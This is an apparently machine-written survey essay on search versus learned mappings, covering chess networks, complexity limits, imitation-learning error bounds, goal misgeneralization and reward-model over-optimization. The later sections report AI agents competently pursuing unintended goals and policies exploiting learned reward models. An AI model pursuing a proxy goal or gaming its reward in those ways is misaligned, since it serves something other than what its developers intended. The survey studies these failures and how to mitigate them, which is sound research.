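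In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that the ratings come from fast online games or tournaments between programs, and that nobody has evaluated the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Full engines are rated on yet another scale, so subtracting 2895 from their ratings would be meaningless. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a computer chess rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026.

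### Later networks without tree search

A newer network has beaten the ChessBench transformer with much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter transformer trained to reproduce the move choices of Leela's tree search. Its policy reached a rating of 2374 with one forward pass per move, in a tournament where the ChessBench transformer's rating was set at 2299. It used 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with the ChessBench transformer's 427 billion. None of the tournament's players used tree search, so the result doesn't show how far the new network is from Stockfish's 2711 or Leela's 2858.

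Some evidence suggests that the gap between policy and search is narrowing. Monroe and colleagues compared their network with an older Leela network of about the same size. Without search, the new network was 278 rating points stronger. With search, in the full Leela engine, it was just over 100 points stronger. A better network therefore seems to help more when it plays alone. The two figures come from different tournaments, though, and rating differences between strong engines tend to be small because they draw so often.

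Miłosz and colleagues further trained a released version of the same network through self-play without search. They expected this to help because copying a search is a slightly wrong goal for a network that will play without searching. Their strongest version gained 17 ± 8 points and scored 52% against the original over 1,000 games. It was the best of many configurations, so some of that gain is probably luck. The training lasted only 2,000 steps, and longer training might do more.

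They also measured how often the original network finds a forced checkmate. A puzzle counts as solved only if the network's top choice at every move still forces checkmate in the required number of moves.

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Implied success on the first move | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

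The second row divides each figure by the one for the next shorter mate. This estimates how often the network finds the first move, assuming the rest of the puzzle is then as hard as an ordinary shorter one. By this estimate, the network misses the first move of a five-move mate about a quarter of the time. Mistakes at later moves therefore explain only part of the decline, and the network is also worse at starting long combinations than short ones.

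Puzzle scores can be a poor guide to playing strength, so a network that matches search on puzzles may not match it in games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. In the ChessBench tests, the transformer solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with search 95.6%, but AlphaZero was 171 points stronger.

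### Is scoring every legal move a search?

Ruoss and colleagues' player does search in the narrow sense, although they describe it as using no explicit search. It examines each candidate move, much as a chess program does when it looks up the result of each legal move in a tablebase, but it has only about 30 candidates to examine and never considers the opponent's replies. Miłosz and colleagues call this a "one-ply value lookup", a ply being one move by one player.

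Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network by behavioural cloning, so it learned to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, without comparing moves. In a test with small networks, each trained on 40 million examples, the version that scored every move was about 250 points stronger than the clone.

Comparing moves may not explain the whole gap. A clone's training data contain only the best move in each position and omit how good the others were. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a clone trained on the engine's full set of preferences would largely close the gap. The policies of AlphaZero, Leela and Chessformer learned from such preferences, and scoring every move instead of playing the policy's top move adds 215, 126 and 92 points, respectively. A one-step comparison therefore seems to help, but probably by less than 250 points.

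The same test included a third network, which rates positions instead of moves. The program uses the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move, then picks the move whose resulting position the network rates worst for the opponent. This version looks one move ahead, while the ChessBench transformer receives the move as an input and never constructs the next position. With equal amounts of data, the two were equally strong to within the margin of error.

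Whether the ChessBench player is an optimizer under the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues depends on whether the player includes the program around the network. The network alone outputs a single estimate and doesn't compare moves. The program compares moves using these explicit estimates, so the two together arguably qualify. This part of the disagreement is about words, since nobody disputes what the program does.

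Two facts about the program are more useful for predicting its behaviour. First, it stops comparing moves once every legal move has a score, so extra time doesn't help it, whereas Leela can use extra time to run more simulations. Second, a programmer could make it play the worst move it can find by having it choose the lowest score instead of the highest. The same change to the clone would produce the moves that Stockfish is least likely to choose, which are not necessarily the worst.

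### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training can replace a given amount of search. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 Hex networks of different sizes for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, Jones tested saved networks with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. At a given playing strength, using ten times as much compute for training reduced the compute needed at decision time by a factor of about 15.

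The relationship was a straight line on logarithmic scales. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, this means that for constant strength

decision-time compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18).

A player with 1/64 of the decision-time compute would need about 34 times the training compute to play equally well. More training can no longer replace search once the tree contains a single position, because the player then makes one forward pass and does no search.

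Training uses far more compute than a single decision, so even at this rate, extra training saves compute overall only after many decisions. If training takes C units of compute and each decision takes s, multiplying training by ten adds 9C and saves 14s/15 per decision, so the two balance after about 9.6C/s decisions. A network trained with as much compute as a million searched moves would have to play 9.6 million moves to recover the extra compute. Jones had expected decision-time search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could substitute for the other so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search has to improve the answer for only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them.

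These figures come from one small game, in which the best players used search and matched perfect play. The networks also learned from games played with search, so the extra training compute included a great deal of searching. The rate therefore does not measure the compute needed to avoid search altogether.

Later work supports parts of this account. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar growth in playing strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros also write that a smaller network may be better when time per move is limited, because each evaluation of a larger one takes longer.

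Monroe and colleagues' tournament allows a rough comparison for chess. Scoring every legal move instead of using Chessformer's policy took 20 times as much compute per move and gained 92 points. Moving from the 9-million-parameter ChessBench transformer to the 270-million-parameter one took 30 times as much and gained 255. This suggests that a larger mapping can be a better use of decision-time compute than a shallow comparison of moves. However, the larger transformer also took more compute to train, and the smaller one had more room to improve because it was the weaker player.

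### What a mapping can do in principle

If a search always finishes within a set number of steps, an engineer can unroll it into a fixed mapping, as with K steps of gradient descent. Unrolling Leela's 400 simulations would produce an enormous fixed mapping that plays the same moves. The theoretical limits therefore concern mappings that are smaller, shallower or faster than the searches they replace.

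The amortization gap is the most practical of these limits because researchers can measure it for a particular trained mapping. In the image models described earlier, Cremer and colleagues also tried a more flexible family of approximations than bell curves. On small colour photographs, this reduced the shortfall due to the family from 14.75 nats to 1.60, but the amortization gap rose from 37.47 to 42.12, which was 96% of the remaining shortfall. The more flexible family was of limited use because the encoder couldn't find the better approximations it allowed.

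This is evidence about average cases, but only for those encoders and their training images. It doesn't prove that a gap must remain. With the flexible family, a larger encoder nearly halved the gap on handwritten digits, from 1.41 to 0.75.

### Limits on depth

Transformers have a more general limitation because their number of layers is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared them with circuits made of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and check the total against a fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

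Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of its input. A transformer processes all parts of its input in parallel, which makes it fast to train, but each layer can add only a limited number of sequential steps.

It follows that no such transformer can solve planning problems exactly at every size. The same is true of checking whether a set of "if A and B, then C" rules is consistent, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which most researchers expect but nobody has proved. Exact limits are hard to establish even for specific tasks. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of skills spreads through a tree of prerequisites,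 and leaves open whether general constant-depth threshold circuits can compute that spread.

The theorem applies to sufficiently large inputs and exact solutions. A transformer that solved 99.9% of planning problems at every size would be consistent with it, so the theorem doesn't show that a transformer will fail on typical cases. It doesn't limit play on an ordinary chessboard, because the board's size is fixed. It also doesn't cover models that take their own earlier output as input, as language models do when they write a chain of thought.

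The ChessBench results show little sign that depth was the main obstacle. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32, so adding layers beyond 8 made almost no difference. At that point, the data or the training method may have been the limit.

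### Limits on size

Suppose a developer can use any amount of computation for training and make the mapping as deep as necessary, but the mapping's size can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Complexity theorists call this arrangement "polynomial advice". An ordinary fast program answers every input of a given length using the same information, prepared in advance, much as a trained mapping uses its weights.

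A theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton makes it unlikely that polynomial advice is enough for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. The idea behind the proof is closely related to amortization. Let φ(x, y) be a quick test of whether y is a good answer to case x, and consider two statements:

1. For every x, there is a y that passes φ(x, y).
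2. There is a small circuit C such that, for every x, the answer C(x) passes φ(x, C(x)).

If a single compact mapping finds a good answer for every case, then every case has a good answer. The converse would also hold if small circuits could solve SAT, because a circuit that detects whether a good answer exists can also construct one. It checks whether any good answer begins with 1, sets the first bit to 1 if so and to 0 otherwise, and then chooses each later bit the same way, keeping the earlier bits fixed.

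"For every" and "there is" would then be interchangeable in this way for all such tests. Questions with any fixed number of alternating choices, such as "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move...", would reduce to questions with only two, so the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) says the hierarchy is firmly believed not to collapse, and uses related results to show that a certain way of compiling planning problems is impossible.

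Unlimited training probably can't produce a compact mapping that solves SAT, but this result concerns worst cases. If no small circuits for SAT exist, any compact mapping must fail on at least one formula at infinitely many sizes. Those failures might still be so rare that nobody would meet one in practice.

### Policies that no preparation makes compact

A SAT solver has to handle every formula of a given length, whereas a chess network has to handle only one set of rules. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) showed that preparing for a single set of rules isn't always enough. The paper studies Markov decision processes, the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, in which actions can have uncertain effects. The developer can study the rules and rewards for as long as necessary before the current state arrives.

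Rules can be much shorter than a table of their consequences. Liberatore's example has ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence describes this system, but a full table would list the probability of getting from each of 1,024 states to every other under each action, about 10.5 million entries. A policy can also be short, such as "always toss the first coin".

Liberatore proved that some short sets of rules have no optimal policy of polynomial size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This doesn't follow from the difficulty of finding a policy, since an answer can be hard to find and still be short. For example, whether a program will ever stop has a yes-or-no answer, but no algorithm can work it out for every program. Jonsson and colleagues proved a similar result for universal plans, which only have to reach a goal.

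Liberatore's theorem leaves open the possibility that a compact policy could be nearly optimal. Allender, Arora and colleagues ruled this out for some problems in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, under another widely believed assumption. In their construction, the environment simulates a checker with limited computing power that asks random questions, and the agent earns a reward if its answers convince the checker that a certain statement is true. If a compact policy could earn even a modest share of the best possible reward, small circuits could solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which complexity theorists doubt.

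Allender and colleagues add that, for suitably chosen statements, every compact policy will do very badly on a non-negligible fraction of states. This is the only circuit or compilation result described here that goes beyond worst cases. However, it applies to problems built for the purpose, and a non-negligible fraction can still be small.

As with universal plans, a planner can avoid these limits only by taking more than polynomial time. If it ran in polynomial time, it would have an equivalent circuit of polynomial size, which the theorem rules out.

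## How each kind behaves in unfamiliar situations

The chess ratings above come from ordinary games, which resemble the games the networks trained on. In unfamiliar cases, a search can do much better or much worse than a fixed mapping.

### The x² example outside its range

The fitted line, y = x − 1/6, came from values of x between 0 and 1. At x = 3 it gives 2.83, although the right answer is 9. Gradient descent has no training range, so it still halves its error at each step. It reaches 7.875 after three steps and comes within 0.01 of 9 after ten.

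Fixed mappings don't always fail here, since one with a squared term gives 9 immediately. But accuracy on familiar cases is a poor guide to which mappings will generalize. Between 0 and 1, the five-entry table with straight lines between its entries was much more accurate than the fitted line. Extending the table's last segment to x = 3 still gives only 4.5, which is far too low.

Now suppose that y is how far a valve is open, so it cannot exceed 1 (fully open), but the solver's objective omits this limit. At x = 3 the right answer is 1. The solver still minimises (y − x²)² and gives 9, so the line's prediction is now closer.

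| Method | Answer at x = 3 | Error if the optimum is 9 | Error if the optimum is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 2.83 | 6.17 | 1.83 |
| Five-entry table, last segment extended | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Gradient descent, three steps from zero | 7.875 | 1.125 | 6.875 |
| Gradient descent, many steps | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Mapping with a squared term | 9 | 0 | 8 |

The methods' ranking reverses, and more gradient descent steps now make the answer worse. The line does better only by luck, because its training didn't reflect the limit. Testing between 0 and 1 wouldn't have revealed the solver's mistake either, since x² never exceeds 1 there. A fixed mapping fails on inputs where it fits the right answers poorly, while a search fails where its model or objective is wrong.

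### Chess with shuffled pieces and new rules

Chess has real examples of both failures. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but the aim of the game is the same. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer, which has 9 million parameters, on this variant. Playing mostly against other programs on Lichess, it had a rating of 2054 at ordinary chess and 1539 at Chess960. They didn't test a search program for comparison, and ratings for different variants aren't on the same scale.

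Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, compared a network with search. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, then had it play 100 games against each of five versions of Stockfish, weakened to skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. They repeated the tournament for Chess960 and for Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns.

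| Player | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, level 4 | 205 | 240 | 384 |
| Stockfish, level 3 | 114 | 169 | 239 |
| Stockfish, level 2 | −27 | 14 | 10 |
| Stockfish, level 1 | −126 | −86 | −61 |
| Stockfish, level 0 | −253 | −227 | −223 |
| Transformer | 88 | −110 | −350 |

The ratings in each column average zero, so they can be compared only within a column. The transformer was 105 points above the average Stockfish version at ordinary chess and 132 points below it at Chess960. By the Elo formula, its expected score against an opponent of average strength fell from about 65% of the points to about 32%.

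The transformer did better against the players on Lichess, most of whom don't search like Stockfish. It was rated 1550 there at ordinary chess, higher than 48.5% of players, and 1571 at Chess960, higher than 42.9%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too.

Horde resembles the case of the missing limit. Ordinary Stockfish can't play this chess variant, because its search aims for checkmate and White has no king. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports many variants. The transformer could play without any changes, and 96% of its moves were legal. According to the win counts for each pairing, it won 76 of 500 games. But once the search had the right rules, even the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish finished above the transformer.

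The network's performance also depended on how unfamiliar the position was. Mészáros and colleagues trained the network without positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of puzzles with familiar ones. They also built extreme positions with up to 15 white knights. In these, 90% of the network's moves were still legal, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary test positions. Its ability to make legal moves generalized much better than its ability to choose good ones.

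The test used a single network, which played one game against deliberately weakened opponents. A stronger policy might lose less. Stockfish also evaluates positions partly with a learned network, so the comparison is between a pure mapping and a search that uses one.

### How mistakes build up over many steps

A policy that acts repeatedly can also create its own unfamiliar situations. A self-driving car that has learned from a careful driver may drift towards the edge of the road, where the driver never went, and then have no examples of how to get back.

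Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound for policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose that a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert encounters, the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the steps. The policy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by at most

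εT².

The bound grows with the square of T because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is also the most any policy could lose.

A policy with this error rate won't necessarily do so badly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers a policy that has the same chance of a mistake at every step and never recovers from the first one. It makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and then loses T − t + 1. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is about 37. A different policy could lose all 100 by always choosing wrongly at the first step and agreeing with the expert in every other situation the expert encounters. Its average error rate would still be 1%.

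Ross and colleagues reduce the problem with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It lets the current policy act, asks the expert what to do in each situation the policy reaches, adds the answers to the training data and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most

uεT

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 5, the bound for the same ε and T is 5 plus the constant. If one mistake can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

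The guarantee requires an expert who can answer questions throughout training, as well as a suitable loss function and unlimited examples in each round. The expert can be a search program, as in AlphaZero's training. In one of their tests, Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner to teach a policy to play *Super Mario Bros.*

Later work suggests that plain imitation is less fragile than the εT² bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied experts that always act the same way in the same situation. They assumed that the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert's policy exactly. Under these assumptions, a learner trained with the standard logarithmic loss needs a number of demonstrations that grows in proportion to T instead of T² to reach a given accuracy. The old bound still holds for any given ε, but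 the new analysis limits errors over whole demonstrations instead of one step at a time. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not increase with longer tasks.

A planner with an imperfect model has a similar problem. Suppose that the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and finds the best policy according to its model. Suppose also that, for every situation and action, the model's probability for any set of next situations is wrong by at most ε. At each step, the real course of events then departs from the predicted one with probability at most ε, so by step t they have parted with probability at most (t − 1)ε. The model's forecast of any policy's total reward is therefore wrong by at most

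ε + 2ε + … + (T − 1)ε = εT(T − 1)/2.

The planner might overestimate the value of its own choice by this much and underestimate the value of the best policy by the same amount, so it can lose up to twice as much, or εT(T − 1). Reinforcement learning researchers call results of this type simulation lemmas.

| System | Bound on the loss | With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that copies an expert | εT², capped at T | 100 |
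| The same, with an equal chance of a first mistake at every step | The sum described above | 37 |
| Policy trained with DAgger, u = 5 | uεT plus a constant | 5 plus a constant |
| Planner with an imperfect model | εT(T − 1), capped at T | 99 |

Using the exact probability of divergence, 1 − (1 − ε)^(t−1), instead of the simpler (t − 1)ε lowers the planner's figure to 73. Either way, the bounds give no general reason to trust planning over imitation, or the reverse.

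In practice, much depends on which error rate the developers can keep low. The imitation bound requires ε to be small only in situations that the expert encounters, which developers can test directly using demonstrations. The planner's bound requires a good model in every situation its plans might reach. A planner also chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to favour plans whose reward the model overestimates.

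All of these bounds depend on the task staying the same. If the road layout changes, an error rate measured on the old roads is weak evidence of how well either system will drive on the new ones.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the cases so far, unfamiliar conditions have made systems less competent, but a system can also remain competent and pursue something its developers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this happening in networks whose internal search has the wrong objective, but Barnett's lunar lander could fail in the same way without searching.

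In Barnett's hypothetical example, developers reward a lander for touching down on a landing pad. The real mark of a pad is a pair of flags, but every pad in training is also red. The resulting controller switches between three rules:

- If there is red ground to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If there is red ground to the right, do the reverse.
- If there is red ground directly below, run both at 35%.

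If the developers then send the lander somewhere with a blue pad and a red crater, it will steer skilfully into the crater.

Barnett argued that a controller like this could become very capable, because the switch could run complex routines, such as ones for proving theorems or finding the fastest route to Paris. A commenter pointed out that finding a route involves search. Barnett agreed that some routines might search, but said the fault would be in the switch that selects them.

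Hubinger thought that such a system fits the mesa-optimizer framework quite well, as an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch. He also tentatively thought that a system would need optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered with the example of a person who will become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Describing that rule is simpler than inventing an objective that the person maximizes. Someone inspecting a network with a tool designed to find a single objective could miss the switch. Hubinger expected a fixed switch to be easy to interpret.

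In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained feedforward networks to play simple video games. In new conditions, the agents kept their capabilities but pursued the wrong goal, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralization.

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at reaching it.

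The agent still collected the moved coin somewhat more often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a small advantage for the standard agent could come just from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also built two tests that other researchers had proposed. In Hubinger's test, an agent trained in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In Barnett's test, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

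In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered.

CoinRun also let researchers compare a policy with the value estimates used to train it. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, even though the estimates fell once it was past the wall. A system with the same training that searched for the highest estimated value would presumably have stopped at the wall. Neither system would have gone back for the coin.

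*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure in a wider range of systems. Its definition is based on behaviour and doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. The system must, however, be able to do the intended task in the new conditions, perhaps after a little tuning, because otherwise the problem might only be a lack of ability.

One agent was trained in a small grid world with apples to collect and monsters to avoid. It could also collect shields, which gave protection but no reward. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and did not have this problem.

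Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced that partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent still followed, and scored far worse than a random policy. It received its own past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of competence.

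Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten examples, each with questions about the values of two unknown variables followed by the answer to an expression. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

Both papers say that goal misgeneralization doesn't require internal search, and neither tested its networks for search. Their results therefore support Barnett's claim that competent behaviour can serve the wrong goal whether or not anyone has shown that the system searches, but they don't establish that these networks contain no search. Many of the tests were designed to produce goal misgeneralization, so they don't show how common it is.

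Later researchers have tried to prevent it. *CoinRun* reports that an agent learned to go for the coin when it continued learning, without rewards, on levels with the coin in new places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates training levels by whether they distinguish the intended goal from a likely substitute. In the keys-and-chests game, most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish them, because an agent that values keys for their own sake will still open the chests eventually. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent takes long detours. The paper's training method aims to minimize worst-case regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score on a level. An agent that does badly on the distinguishing levels has high regret there, even if those levels are rare.

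### Optimizing against a learned score

A search can also find options unlike those its objective was trained on when that objective is learned, as with a reward model that scores a language model's responses. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can both keep raising the score while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for both methods. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses in which the large model had labelled the better one. They then optimized responses against a smaller model and tracked the true score.

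They measured how far each method had moved from the original language model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in true score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n formula passed a real test, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it worked up to n = 60,000.

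In both formulas, the true score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 samples. The gain disappears entirely at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples to reach. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

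At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved the responses less than best-of-n sampling did, and also over-optimized less. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, since a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the score, so this result may not mean that reinforcement learning is safer. When they compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the results were much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between that score and the true score, but it reached a higher peak true score.

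They attribute most of the eventual decline to the reward model going off-distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even when answers have become far too long. The search then fails because its objective is a learned mapping that is no longer accurate. This problem was smaller for larger reward models and those trained on more data.

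Developers can remedy this much as DAgger does, by collecting new comparisons between responses from the optimized policy, retraining the reward model and continuing to optimize. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final true score from reinforcement learning, if α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d. They did not test this prediction.

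A policy can over-optimize even if no system ever searches against a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods well too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

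Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true scores of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true scores and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound applies to any method of choosing responses that relies on the comparisons, so it covers searches and trained policies alike.

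Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest learned reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score from best-of-n sampling, and 99.1% for an idealized version of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to high-scoring responses in a large sample. Log M fitted almost as well for this model but significantly worse for the two larger ones. They did not train a policy, so the close agreement between the methods may not carry over fully to real reinforcement learning.

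If the peak is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. A search that uses a learned objective is limited by both compute and data, whereas Millidge expected compute to limit direct optimizers and data to limit amortized ones. Beyond a certain n, drawing more samples stops helping and can make the responses worse, and the developers need more comparisons to improve them further.

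## Whether training favours networks that search internally

The researchers who studied goal misgeneralization did not check whether their networks searched internally. We can still ask, without looking inside a network, whether its training was likely to produce search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a section of a 2019 work by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, discusses which tasks and training methods make internal search more likely.

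### The compression argument

Their best-known argument has three steps:

1. Some tasks require a policy with very complex behaviour.
2. Training tends to favour simple learned algorithms over complicated ones that perform equally well.
3. A search procedure with an objective can be a short description of complex behaviour, because it works out the details only when it needs them.

Other things being equal, training for such tasks should therefore tend to produce search.

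Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze. If the route passes 1,000 junctions and goes left or right at each, writing it down takes 1,000 bits. A program that explores any maze until it finds the exit has the same length however long the route is. If training preferred short programs strongly enough, it could produce a solver for all mazes from a single training maze. By the same reasoning, they expect no search in a network that plays tic-tac-toe, because simple rules are enough for perfect play.

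They also model how the variety of tasks matters. Suppose that training supplies x bits of optimization, and that there are N kinds of case, each requiring a completely different policy. Building a network that can do P bits of optimization on each case as it arises uses up f(P) of the x bits. Training spreads the rest over the N kinds, so each case gets

P + (x − f(P)) / N

bits in total. Here is the best choice of P for the made-up values x = 9,000 and f(P) = 10P²:

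| Kinds of case | Best P | Bits per case with that P | Bits per case without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 450.5 | 450 |
| 200 | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 30 | 4.5 |

With 20 kinds of case, search adds almost nothing. With 2,000, it pays to spend all of the training on the ability to search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it makes the strong assumption that each kind of case needs its own policy. For example, a network that has learned to square its input doesn't need separate tuning for each input. Variety favours search only if no simple rule covers most of the cases. Hubinger and colleagues thought chess was varied enough that a network playing it well on its own would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

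Other conditions work against search. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. A penalty on running time should also discourage search, because it favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training. Hubinger and colleagues expected many networks of the time to rely mostly on heuristics, because developers used far more compute to train them than to run them.

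### The fixed-budget reply

Vendrov rejects the second step, at least for the kind of simplicity that the third step needs. Shuffling a list until it happens to be in order is perhaps the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Human programmers often prefer short programs to save their own time. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a computation whose size the developers have already fixed. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation that such a network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better heuristic.

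Searching can waste a network's fixed compute budget. In the x² example, the network can't take a gradient step without computing x², so it would do better to output x² immediately than to use three stages to reach 0.875x².

Vendrov allows for exceptions. A new random maze has few regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so a network may have to do most of the work of a search anyway. Searching then adds little work, and a preference for simplicity could tip training towards it. Evolution is another exception, because genes have to specify a brain in far less space than a full description would take. Future training methods might have a similar limit. The reply also leaves open that gradient descent could produce control without search, even if the controller represents a goal, as a thermostat does when it compares the actual temperature with the desired one.

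Hubinger and colleagues also expect time limits to discourage search, so the main disagreement is about how strongly gradient descent prefers short descriptions. Wentworth argues that this preference arises indirectly. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find it.

Vendrov answered that training with a penalty on large weights finds networks with small weights, which isn't the same as finding short programs. If large models contained short programs, developers should be able to shrink them ten- or a hundredfold, but Vendrov's impression in 2022 was that quality fell sharply after about twofold. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some tentative mathematical evidence that small weights and short programs might be roughly equivalent forms of simplicity. Vendrov said that this would be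 a crux, but they didn't settle it in that exchange.

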